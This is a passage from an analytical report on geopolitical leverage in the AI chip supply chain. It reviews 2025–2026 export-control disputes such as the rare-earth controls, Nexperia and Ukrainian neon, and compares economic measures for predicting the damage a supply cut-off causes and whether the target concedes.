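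Neither government carried out its full threat. After Trump and Xi Jinping met on October 30, China suspended the October rules before most of them had taken effect. The United States suspended its new Affiliates Rule for a year from November 10 (Jones Day, *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule, China Pauses Rare Earth Export Controls*, 2025). The rule had extended American export restrictions on listed companies to any firm at least half owned by those companies. It was a substantial control to give up, because without it Chinese companies can avoid the restrictions by buying through subsidiaries.

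The October 2025 rules remain suspended, but only for short periods at a time. On November 9, 2026, China extended the suspension by another two months, to January 10, 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The suspension never covered the April 2025 licensing, which still applies, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

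This episode is the clearest evidence for the view that leverage belongs to whoever can order and withstand a cut-off. Both governments could order one within days. American carmakers began closing plants within weeks, while Chinese chip designers could keep working with the electronic design automation (EDA) software they had. The United States had a much larger share of chip value added and almost the entire EDA market, but it needed the cut-offs to end sooner than China did. Nobody could have predicted this from a ranking of countries by their semiconductor industries, because rare earths barely count towards it.

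### Nexperia's two-cent chips

Nexperia makes simple chips such as diodes and transistors, which carmakers use in everything from headlights to brakes. In 2024 it sold more than 100 billion chips for about $2 billion, or about two cents each. The company is Dutch, but the Chinese firm Wingtech bought it in 2019. Nexperia makes most of its wafers in Germany and Britain and sends about 70% of its output to China for packaging.

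Wingtech had been on a US export blacklist since December 2024, and the Affiliates Rule of September 29, 2025, extended the restrictions to its subsidiary Nexperia. A day later, the Dutch economy minister used a 1952 emergency law to take control of Nexperia's major decisions. He said its Chinese chief executive was moving technology and money out of Europe. Court papers later showed that American officials had told the Dutch in June that the chief executive would probably have to be replaced if Nexperia wanted an exemption. An Amsterdam court suspended the chief executive in October and transferred nearly all of Wingtech's voting power in Nexperia to an independent administrator.

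On October 4, China barred Nexperia's Chinese operation from exporting its chips. Honda stopped its plant in Celaya, Mexico, on October 28 and cut production in the United States and Canada. It expected the shortage to reduce its annual operating profit by 150 billion yen (about $1 billion), which is about half of Nexperia's annual sales. Other carmakers tried to buy chips from brokers, and the German parts maker Bosch reduced some workers' hours.

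Nexperia had a 40% share of basic car chips, and Infineon, Onsemi and others sell similar parts. Its share contributes only 1,600 points to the HHI, compared with about 9,800 for gallium. But for a few months its chips were as hard to replace as if it had been a monopoly, because a carmaker has to test a replacement before putting it into a braking system, and the other suppliers couldn't immediately add enough capacity.

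The dispute also undermines a Forbes columnist's 2021 claim that China's position in packaging gave it no significant leverage. Plants elsewhere could eventually do the work, but Nexperia was using plants in China at the time. The Dutch side also had some leverage, because the Chinese plant needed European wafers. Nexperia stopped sending them in late October, which prolonged the shortage.

China began exempting chips for civilian use in early November, after the Trump–Xi meeting, and the Dutch minister suspended his order on November 19. China had wanted that order withdrawn, so the suspension was a concession, although the minister called it a gesture of goodwill. It was incomplete, because the court's decision still kept Wingtech from running Nexperia. The two halves of Nexperia also kept fighting over wafers and payments, and Honda paused plants in Japan and China for several days around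 New Year because it was short of chips.

Elliott and Jackson's model doesn't explain why a shortage of cheap chips would stop car production instead of affecting less valuable products. In this case, the reason was probably that carmakers needed diodes they had already approved, so they couldn't simply outbid a toy maker for a similar one. An AI chipmaker would have the same problem with an unfamiliar photoresist or substrate film.

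### The loss of Ukrainian neon

Chip production did not fall in 2022 when the war in Ukraine cut off a major source of neon, which suggests that high concentration and a low price are not enough to make an input dangerous. The lasers in deep ultraviolet lithography machines run on a gas mixture that is mostly neon. Before the war, two Ukrainian companies, Ingas in Mariupol and Cryoin in Odesa, purified about half of the world's chip-grade neon. Both stopped when Russia invaded. Chipmakers used about 540 tonnes of neon in 2021, which would have cost only around $40 million at Chinese market prices that autumn.

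Neon prices rose many times over, but no major chipmaker reported stopping a production line. One reason is that chipmakers had already been through a smaller neon crisis. After Russia's first attack on Ukraine in 2014, neon prices rose by 600%, according to Goodman and colleagues, and chipmakers paid the higher prices and learned to recycle the gas. Laser makers reduced the amount of neon their machines needed. By 2022, many chipmakers held larger stocks and had other suppliers. ASML said it got less than a fifth of the neon it used from the affected region.

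Suppliers could also replace the lost neon using existing technology. Steel plants collect neon as a by-product when they separate oxygen from air, and other companies can purify it. In South Korea, the steelmaker POSCO had begun producing neon just before the invasion. By October 2022, SK hynix was getting about 40% of its neon from domestic producers. Falling demand for memory chips later that year probably helped too, since fabs running below capacity need less neon.

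South Korea still depended on foreign gas. Han (2022) reported in *Dependence on Chinese Semiconductor Raw Materials Increasing Every Year for 5 Years* that China's share of South Korea's imports of neon and several other chip materials had grown between 2018 and July 2022. A country that switches suppliers in an emergency may come to rely on one more likely to use the supply for coercion.

Nobody cut off the neon to win a concession, so the case is evidence only about the damage a cutoff causes. It fits the replacement view best, because stocks and recycling kept the fabs running until other producers could expand. Under the short-run model, losing a supplier with half the market would have caused large losses.

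### Damage and concessions

In these cases, the damage was only loosely related to the concessions won. Nexperia's customers lost more production than anyone in the Japanese or gallium disputes, but China got back only part of what it wanted. The EDA halt caused little visible damage but helped the United States get magnets.

The size of the demand is part of the explanation. In Clayton and colleagues' model, a target gives in only if complying would harm it less than the cut-off would. Japan wanted a democratic government to undo the effects of its own Supreme Court's ruling on an issue many Koreans cared about deeply. Even a serious shortage might not have been enough to make it comply. In June 2025, the United States and China each mainly wanted the other to lift restrictions it had imposed within the previous three months, which was much easier to grant.

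That also makes the concessions look larger than they were. If each side introduces a restriction and then trades it away, both can claim a success although little has changed. The suspension of the Affiliates Rule, for example, was a real gain for China compared with early October 2025, but hardly any gain compared with that August, before the rule existed. The return of the H20 was similar, since the United States had restricted that chip only in April.

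A supplier also does better if it can control the timing. China can still approve a few magnet licenses when talks go well and slow down when they don't, as it has done before. Ukraine's neon producers had no such choice. Japan's licensing system gave it similar control in 2019, but every delay gave Korean companies another reason to look elsewhere. The rare-earth controls will eventually push buyers to do the same. American and European governments are already paying for new mines and magnet plants, although heavy rare earths are much harder to replace than hydrogen fluoride was.

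### Threats that leave no record

The six cases are a small sample, and some of them are not independent. The EDA halt, the rare-earth controls, the Nexperia dispute and the suspension of the gallium ban were all connected with one negotiation between the United States and China in 2025. That negotiation also covered tariffs and soybean purchases, so no one can say how much each export control contributed to the result.

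Successful threats are also the easiest to miss, because a government that fears losing an essential input may drop a policy before anyone makes a public threat. The October 2025 rare-earth rules are a partial exception, because China published them and then suspended most of them before using them. The American campaign against ASML's EUV sale became known mainly because officials talked to reporters. After suspending the Affiliates Rule, the United States may have held back further chip controls because it feared losing rare earths or because the Trump administration wanted to sell more chips to China, and the public record would look much the same in either case.

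The cut-offs that did happen were probably milder than the ones that matter most for AI chips, because governments tend to choose restrictions whose harm to themselves they can tolerate, and they often approve enough licenses to avoid a disaster. In 2019, Japan issued licenses for EUV resist, so the dispute did not show whether Samsung's newest production lines would stop without the Japanese supply. No government has tested this since.

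## Which measures best predict leverage over AI chips

Nobody knows what would happen if Japan stopped selling EUV resist, and governments don't want to test it. To compare chokepoints in advance, they need a measure that predicts how much a cut-off would hurt the target and whether the target would give in. The available measures predict damage better than concessions, and the most useful one requires information that companies rarely publish.

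### Market share and the HHI

Value-added share is the easiest measure to look up, but photoresist and substrate film barely affect it because they earn so little. Market share in one narrow step, such as mask blanks, is closer to what matters to a buyer. The HHI also reflects how the other suppliers divide the rest of the market.

That extra information may not help predict the effect of a cut-off. Suppose one country has 60% of a market. The index is 5,200 if a second country has the other 40%, but only 3,640 if forty countries have 1% each. A buyer that loses the largest supplier loses 60% of its supply in both cases, and one large rival may find it easier to expand than forty small ones.

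Akimitsu collected Herfindahl-Hirschman index figures for July 2026 on market concentration, from the cloud companies that rent out AI chips to the EUV scanners that print them. US antitrust agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, which is about seven for cloud computing and one for EUV scanners. The last column of the table treats all of a country's firms as a single supplier. "At least" means the figure leaves out smaller suppliers.

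| Step | Largest suppliers | HHI by firm | HHI by country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud computing | Three firms, 63% | 1,410 | At least 4,000 |
| EDA software | Three firms, 74% | 2,030 | At least 9,200 |
| HBM | SK hynix, 57% | 4,174 | 6,600 to 6,700 |
| Accelerators | Nvidia, 86% | At least 7,400 | At least 9,400 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 | At least 8,100 |
| EUV scanners | ASML, 100% | 10,000 | 10,000 |

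EDA software has one of the lowest scores by firm and one of the highest by country. The country score, which rests on Lin's older data, is the better guide to coercion, because the US government stopped all three main companies from selling to China in the same week in 2025. The firm score is still useful to a chip designer worried about prices or a supplier's bankruptcy.

The result also depends on how the market is defined. Akimitsu gives Taiwan 92% of leading-edge logic fabrication, which implies a country index of at least 8,464. BCG and SIA give Taiwan 69% and South Korea 31% of all capacity below 10 nanometers in 2022, which implies an index of 5,722. The sources for the 92% include a 2021 report, so some of the difference may come from the date.

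Akimitsu warns that concentration isn't the same as market power. A company with a large share may be unable to raise its price if newcomers can enter easily or its customers are powerful. Concentration can also overstate the power to cut off supply. Gallium scores 9,804, but that score reflects only current production. Western refineries process about a third of the world's alumina and recover almost none of the gallium dissolved in it. Akimitsu cites an estimate that existing bauxite and zinc processing could yield five times the gallium the world now produces, if refiners installed the equipment to recover it.

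### Counting everything made with an input

Disruption centrality, which Elliott and Jackson define using their short-run model, is the share of GDP that would disappear if one producer stopped completely. The calculation works down the supply chain. For each buyer,

d(buyer) = the largest value, among its inputs, of Σ d(supplier) × s

where d is the fraction of output that a firm loses and s is the fraction of an input that the buyer gets from a particular supplier. The last step multiplies the value of each final good by the fraction lost, adds up the results and divides by GDP.

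Suppose a film maker stops production. A substrate maker that buys half its film from that company loses 50% of its output. A packaging firm that gets 60% of its substrates from that substrate maker then loses 30% of its own output. If the packaging firm finishes 80% of the world's accelerators, world accelerator output falls by 24%. With accelerator sales of $200 billion a year, the loss is $48 billion a year. The film maker's disruption centrality is the sum of this loss and the losses in any other products that use its film, divided by world GDP.

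This calculation doesn't use the price of film, so disruption centrality is almost the opposite of a value-added share. It ranks photoresist well above HBM, because every chip needs photoresist while nearly all HBM goes into accelerators and similar chips. That ranking would be useful to a government worried about its whole economy. For AI chips alone, the measure is much less informative, because it gives the same score to every input that all accelerators need and that has only one supplier.

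The measure also handles machines badly, because it treats a missing EUV scanner like a missing consumable such as photoresist. Its score for EUV is closer to the damage after many years than to the damage in the first year.

### The target's loss for each percent lost at home

Neither market share nor disruption centrality includes the cost of a cut-off to the country that orders it. Elliott and Jackson's power ratio does:

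power of A over B = the largest possible value of (% of GDP lost in B) / (% of GDP lost in A)

Country A can choose which exports or imports to restrict and which customers to exempt. The ratio uses the choice that causes B the largest loss relative to A's own.

In their example, country A has 70 workers and country B has 50, all on the same wage. A makes a part that B's factories need and sells them ten units. If A sells only nine, one of its workers is idle. In B, the shortage idles five workers across the factories that use the part, the factories that finish the product and a domestic supplier. A loses 1/70 of its GDP, or 1.4%, and B loses 5/50, or 10%, which is seven times A's percentage loss.

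B can hurt A only by refusing to buy the part, which hurts B as much as before, so B's power over A is 1/7. The ratio stays at 7 if A withholds more of the part. If A sold B none of it, ten of A's 70 workers would be idle, and so would everyone in B.

Higher value added weakens the supplier's leverage here, because it is what the supplier gives up by withholding the part. Elliott and Jackson give Chinese rare earths as a real example of a cheap input that a country can withhold. A country with a high value-added share may well have such inputs too, but the share doesn't show whether it does.

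A ratio can be high even when both losses are tiny. A ban that costs the target 0.001% of GDP and the supplier 0.000001% has a ratio of 1,000, but neither government would notice it. Anyone using the ratio should therefore also look at the target's total loss. Elliott and Jackson also calculate the greatest loss a country can impose for each amount it is willing to lose itself. This measure is more informative but takes more work to calculate.

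The basic ratio also assumes that other countries spread shortages across customers in proportion to normal deliveries. If they can choose whom to supply, they may shift some of the damage back to the country where the shortage began. TSMC, for example, could respond to a shortage of Japanese photoresist by cutting deliveries to Japanese customers first. Elliott and Jackson show that such responses can change the ratio substantially.

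### Dependence on imports that are hard to replace

The power ratio requires a detailed map of the supply chain. Liu and Yang (2025), in *International Power*, use trade statistics instead, which are available for most countries. They define one country's dependence on another as

dependence of B on A = Σ (1/θ) × (B's imports of a good from A) / (B's total imports)

where θ is the good's trade elasticity, which is higher when buyers can switch more easily between countries. A's power over B is B's dependence on A minus A's dependence on B. Suppose a tenth of B's imports are chemicals from A, with an elasticity of 2, and another tenth are clothes from A, with an elasticity of 5. B's dependence is 0.1/2 + 0.1/5 = 0.07. If A's dependence on B is 0.02, A's power over B is 0.05.

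Liu and Yang calculated this imbalance for pairs of countries from 2001 to 2021 and compared it with 19 million recorded events between governments, from requests for talks to military threats. When the imbalance between two countries grew by one standard deviation, they had 38.4% more dealings the following year, or 18.8% more when calculated at the median. The effect was much stronger for goods with low elasticities or complex production. This is good evidence that the difficulty of replacing imports matters as well as the amount imported.

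More dealings don't necessarily mean more concessions. Liu and Yang say they can't assess the outcomes because nobody can observe what would have happened without the talks.

The measure is also poorly suited to chip inputs. It uses the broadest sections of the customs code, so lithography machines are in the same category as refrigerators. It weights inputs by what buyers spend on them, so it would give little weight to the three chemicals that Japan restricted in 2019, which were less than 0.1% of South Korea's imports. EDA licenses don't appear in goods trade, and an Nvidia accelerator shipped from Taiwan generally counts as a Taiwanese export. The main version also leaves out the exporter's own loss, on the grounds that it is usually small.

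### Ending all trade between two countries

Bhattathiripad and Veetil (2026), in *Economic Power in International Trade*, estimated how much each side would lose if two economies stopped trading with each other. They used a 2022 OECD table of what 50 industries in 80 economies buy from one another, and simulated a complete break in trade between each of the 3,160 pairs of economies.

Prices stay fixed in the simulations. A buyer that loses a supplier turns to its other suppliers of the same input, in proportion to what it already buys from them, and sellers look for new customers in the same way. In the main version, a tenth of the banned trade continues through evasion, and 30% of the rest finds no replacement. Producers that are short of inputs make less, which causes shortages elsewhere, until the model settles at a lower level of output. Bhattathiripad and Veetil compare the percentage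 losses, a and b, of the two economies:

asymmetry = (a − b) / (a + b)

Asymmetry runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that both sides lose equally. A break between China and the United States would cost China 1.37% of its economic activity and the United States 0.56%, for an asymmetry of 0.42. In the median pair, one side loses 4.4 times as much as the other. The United States is the stronger side in all 79 of its relationships, and China in 78.

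The results give little support to a value-added view of trade. The country with a trade surplus is the stronger side in only 54% of pairs, hardly better than chance. At the median, losing a dollar of purchased inputs reduces a country's activity by $2.70, compared with $1.60 for losing a dollar of sales. The inputs a country needs to buy therefore seem to matter more than its income from sales.

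The ranking is almost useless for AI chips, though. Taiwan's trade-weighted average advantage over its partners is −0.50, third from last among the 25 largest economies. The Netherlands has −0.19, South Korea −0.23 and Japan 0.06. These figures are plausible for a complete break in trade. If Taiwan and China stopped trading, Taiwan would lose 7.4% of its activity and China only 0.6%. But the model puts chips in the same industry as other computers and electronics, and it treats products from one industry as interchangeable. In the model, a buyer that loses TSMC's processors can therefore replace some of them with another supplier's circuit boards.

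Economic size explains most of the rest. The larger economy is the stronger side in 94% of pairs, mainly because the same loss in dollars is a smaller percentage of its output. Size matters a lot in a long trade war, but a government can't use it to identify which input to worry about.

### Replacement time less stocks

The last candidate is the simplest to explain. If a buyer loses a fraction w of its supply, has stocks for S months of normal use and needs T months to find a replacement, then

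months without enough supply = T − S / w

A negative answer means the stocks will last until the lost supply is replaced. A fab that loses all its photoresist deliveries, has three months' stock and needs three years to replace the deliveries would face a shortage of 33 months. If it lost only half its deliveries, the stock would last six months and the shortage would last 30 months. Multiplying the length of the shortage by the output lost each month gives a rough estimate of the damage.

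A measure based on replacement time can use what engineers know about the alternatives, which market shares and elasticities for whole industries leave out. But it can be wrong by years, because replacement time is usually a judgment. Buyers may also find a partial substitute early or learn to use less, so a shortage rarely stays equally severe until a fixed date.

### Eight inputs compared

The next table covers eight inputs. An (e) marks a rough estimate, and a dash marks missing data. The column for the supplier's own loss shows the leading country's yearly sales of the input as a percentage of its GDP, and every figure in it is a rough estimate.

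| Input | Market value per year | Leading country's share | Replacement time | Buyers' stocks | Supplier's own loss (% of GDP) | Who can order a halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV scanners | €11.6 billion | Netherlands, 100% | Over 10 years in China (e) | Installed machines | 1.0 | Netherlands; US through parts |
| Photoresist | $3 billion (e) | Japan, about 90% | 3 years or more (e) | Up to 3 months | 0.06 | Japan, except for plants abroad |
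| Substrate film | $0.5 billion (e) | Japan, over 95% | 2 to 5 years (e) | – | 0.01 | Japan |
| Leading-edge fabrication | $90 billion (e) | Taiwan, 69% or 92% | 4 years or more (e) | – | 9 | Taiwan; US through tools |
| HBM | $35 billion (e) | South Korea, 78% or 79% | 2 to 5 years (e) | Chinese stockpile; otherwise – | 1.5 | South Korea; US through tools |
| Advanced packaging | $10 billion (e) | Taiwan, about 90% | 1 to 3 years (e) | Finished accelerators only | 1.0 | Taiwan; US through tools |
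| EDA software and core IP | $20 billion (e) | US, 96% of EDA (about 2021) | 5 years or more (e) | Installed software | 0.06 | US |
| Accelerator design | $200 billion (e) | US, about 97% | None for a weaker chip | Installed chips | 0.6 | US |

The own-loss figures are mostly too high, since a country would probably keep supplying itself and would save the cost of making what it didn't sell. They also leave out retaliation, which could cost far more than the lost sales. But the differences are still large enough to be informative. Taiwan would give up sales worth around 9% of its GDP by stopping leading-edge fabrication, roughly 900 times the share of GDP Japan would give up by stopping film.

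The order of the eight inputs changes almost completely with the measure:

| Measure | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Market value | Accelerators, fabrication, HBM | Photoresist, film |
| Leading country's share | EUV scanners, accelerators, EDA | HBM or fabrication |
| Disruption centrality | Photoresist, EDA | HBM, packaging |
| Power ratio, if each cut-off did equal damage | Film, photoresist, EDA | HBM, fabrication |
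| Replacement time less stocks | Fabrication, photoresist, film | Packaging, accelerators |

Film and photoresist rank last by market value but first on the power ratio. Accelerator design ranks high on market value and share but low on replacement time, because Huawei and others already sell weaker chips. Photoresist is near the top on all three measures that include damage, and would probably stay there even if the estimates were wrong by a year or two. Film's ranking is less certain, because nobody outside the industry seems to know how much of it substrate makers keep in storage.

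EUV scanners have the longest replacement time in the table but are missing from the last row, because their rank depends on how fast installed machines would fail without servicing. A Dutch ban on new machines alone and one that also covered servicing could rank near opposite ends.

Value-added share ranks the stages of the supply chain in a similar order to market value, with design first and materials near the bottom. Value-added share therefore comes closest to predicting which cut-offs governments would not order because of the cost to their own economies. Taiwan could do more damage by stopping fabrication than by almost anything else, but it would wreck its own economy.

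### Checking the measures against past cut-offs

The supply cut-offs since 2019 are a small test of how well these measures predict damage. For each one, the next table gives the lowest HHI possible given the leading supplier's share, how long stocks lasted, and how long buyers took to find a replacement.

| Cut-off | Lowest possible HHI | Stocks | Replacement | Did production stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
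| Chinese gallium | 9,800 | About 2 months | Mostly ready before the ban | No known stoppage |
| American EDA software | 9,200 | Installed software | Years away | No |
| Chinese rare earths | 8,100 | Weeks to months | Years away for some elements | Yes |
| Japanese hydrogen fluoride | 4,900 | Up to 3 months | Within about 3 months | No |
| Ukrainian neon | 2,500 | Weeks to months, with half the supply left | Several months | No |
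| Nexperia's chips | 1,600 | A few weeks | Several months | Yes |

The HHI predicts leverage poorly, since the two cut-offs that stopped factories have the third-highest score and the lowest. Market share has the same problem, because each HHI score is the leading share squared. Value-added share does no better, because neither rare earths nor two-cent diodes would give a country a high rank in the chip industry.

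The low price of Nexperia's chips and of the magnets rightly doesn't reduce their disruption centrality. But the measure assumes that buyers have no stocks and other suppliers can't expand, so it would have predicted large losses from gallium and neon that didn't happen.

Replacement time minus stocks fits all six cases reasonably well. Neon is the most borderline case, and recycling probably made the difference. But the replacement times in the table were worked out in hindsight, so the fit is less impressive than it looks. Before the gallium ban, the US Geological Survey expected much larger losses than buyers seem to have suffered, and someone using this measure in 2023 might have made the same mistake.

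A fairer test would use estimates that engineers wrote down before a supply cut-off. Carmakers, for instance, knew roughly how long they took to approve a new diode, so they could have predicted that losing Nexperia's supply would cause trouble. For EUV resist, the equivalent estimate would have to come from TSMC, Samsung or Intel.

### Predicting who gives in

The power ratio was designed for disputes between governments, and the Japanese case shows how misleading it can be. Goodman and colleagues calculated that Korean firms would lose about 250 times as much in sales as Japanese firms. Japan's economy was about three times the size of South Korea's, so if lost sales reduced GDP at the same rate in both countries, the ratio in percentages of GDP would have been close to 800. That is more than 100 times the ratio in Elliott and Jackson's example, yet South Korea conceded nothing for over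 three years.

Part of the explanation is that Japan kept approving most shipments and South Korea found other suppliers of hydrogen fluoride. The ratio also leaves out the cost of complying, which Clayton and colleagues' model includes but trade tables don't report.

Bhattathiripad and Veetil tested their measure on past sanctions. They collected 36 decisions between 1998 and 2022 in which governments began restricting trade in goods, and recalculated each side's losses from the trade table for the date of each decision. The side that started the dispute was stronger in 32 of the 36. In nine cases of retaliation, the retaliating side was stronger in only three. They repeated the test on 185 episodes in the Global Sanctions Data Base, and the stronger side had acted first in 170.

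This is the most direct validation of any of these measures, but it has a serious weakness. The United States and China started 17 of the 36 disputes, and the measure ranks them above nearly every other country. Without those two countries, the result in the larger database is still 94 of 109. But the measure agrees with economic size in 94% of all pairs, so assuming that the larger economy would act first might have worked almost as well.

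The test also covers only who starts disputes, so it doesn't show whether the measure predicts who wins them. The United States is stronger than China on the 2022 data, but in 2025 it needed rare earths before China needed design software. This doesn't refute the measure, since neither country ended all trade with the other, but it shows that the result for a complete break in trade can be a poor guide when each government withholds only selected goods.

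Liu and Yang's test is similarly limited because it covers dealings between governments rather than concessions. Elliott and Jackson illustrate the power ratio with invented economies. None of this work provides a validated index of leverage over AI chips, and six recent cut-offs are too few to create one.

For a decision about a particular chip input, the best starting point is the time needed to replace it minus the time stocks would last. The power ratio is useful next because it shows whether the supplier could withstand the cut-off, but it should be recalculated with the losses that would remain after stocks and substitutes are used. A government would still have to check who can order the halt and compare the target's loss from the cut-off with what it would lose by complying.

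### What companies don't disclose

The main obstacle is missing data. Chipmakers know which suppliers they have approved for each process, how long approval took and how much material they have in storage, but they have good reasons to keep this secret. A supplier that knew it had no approved rival could charge more, and a hostile government could use the information to choose a target.

Researchers can recover some links between firms from public sources. In *Reconstructing temporal multi-relational firm networks at scale using large language models*, Köse, Diem and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to extract supply links, partnerships and ownership ties among more than 1,300 firms from 170 million archived web pages of semiconductor companies. They compared the supply links with those in S&P Capital IQ, a commercial database. Among firms in both sources, the web pages gave 1,692 supply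 links and the database gave 3,031, but only 380 were the same.

Such a small overlap suggests that both sources miss most links. If they were independent samples, the 380 matches would imply about 13,500 links among those firms, of which the two sources together had found about a third. They probably aren't independent, because both are more likely to include well-known relationships, so the true total could be higher. Errors by the AI model and differences in the years covered also make the estimate rougher.

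*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 13,000 public documents to map relationships among about 9,700 organizations. The search started from 36 AI model developers, and coverage is best around the largest of them. The map leaves out private deals, so it is likely to be weakest for the film, glass and chemical suppliers several steps away from those developers, for which market value is also the worst guide to leverage.

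Even a complete map of who supplies whom wouldn't be enough to predict leverage. It could show that Ajinomoto supplies a substrate maker, but not whether that maker has also approved Sekisui's film, or whether it holds two weeks' or six months' supply. Governments can collect such information in confidence, as the US Commerce Department did when it surveyed chipmakers and their customers about stocks during the 2021 shortage. Such a survey would have to be repeated often, because a buyer can use up its stocks in a single busy quarter.
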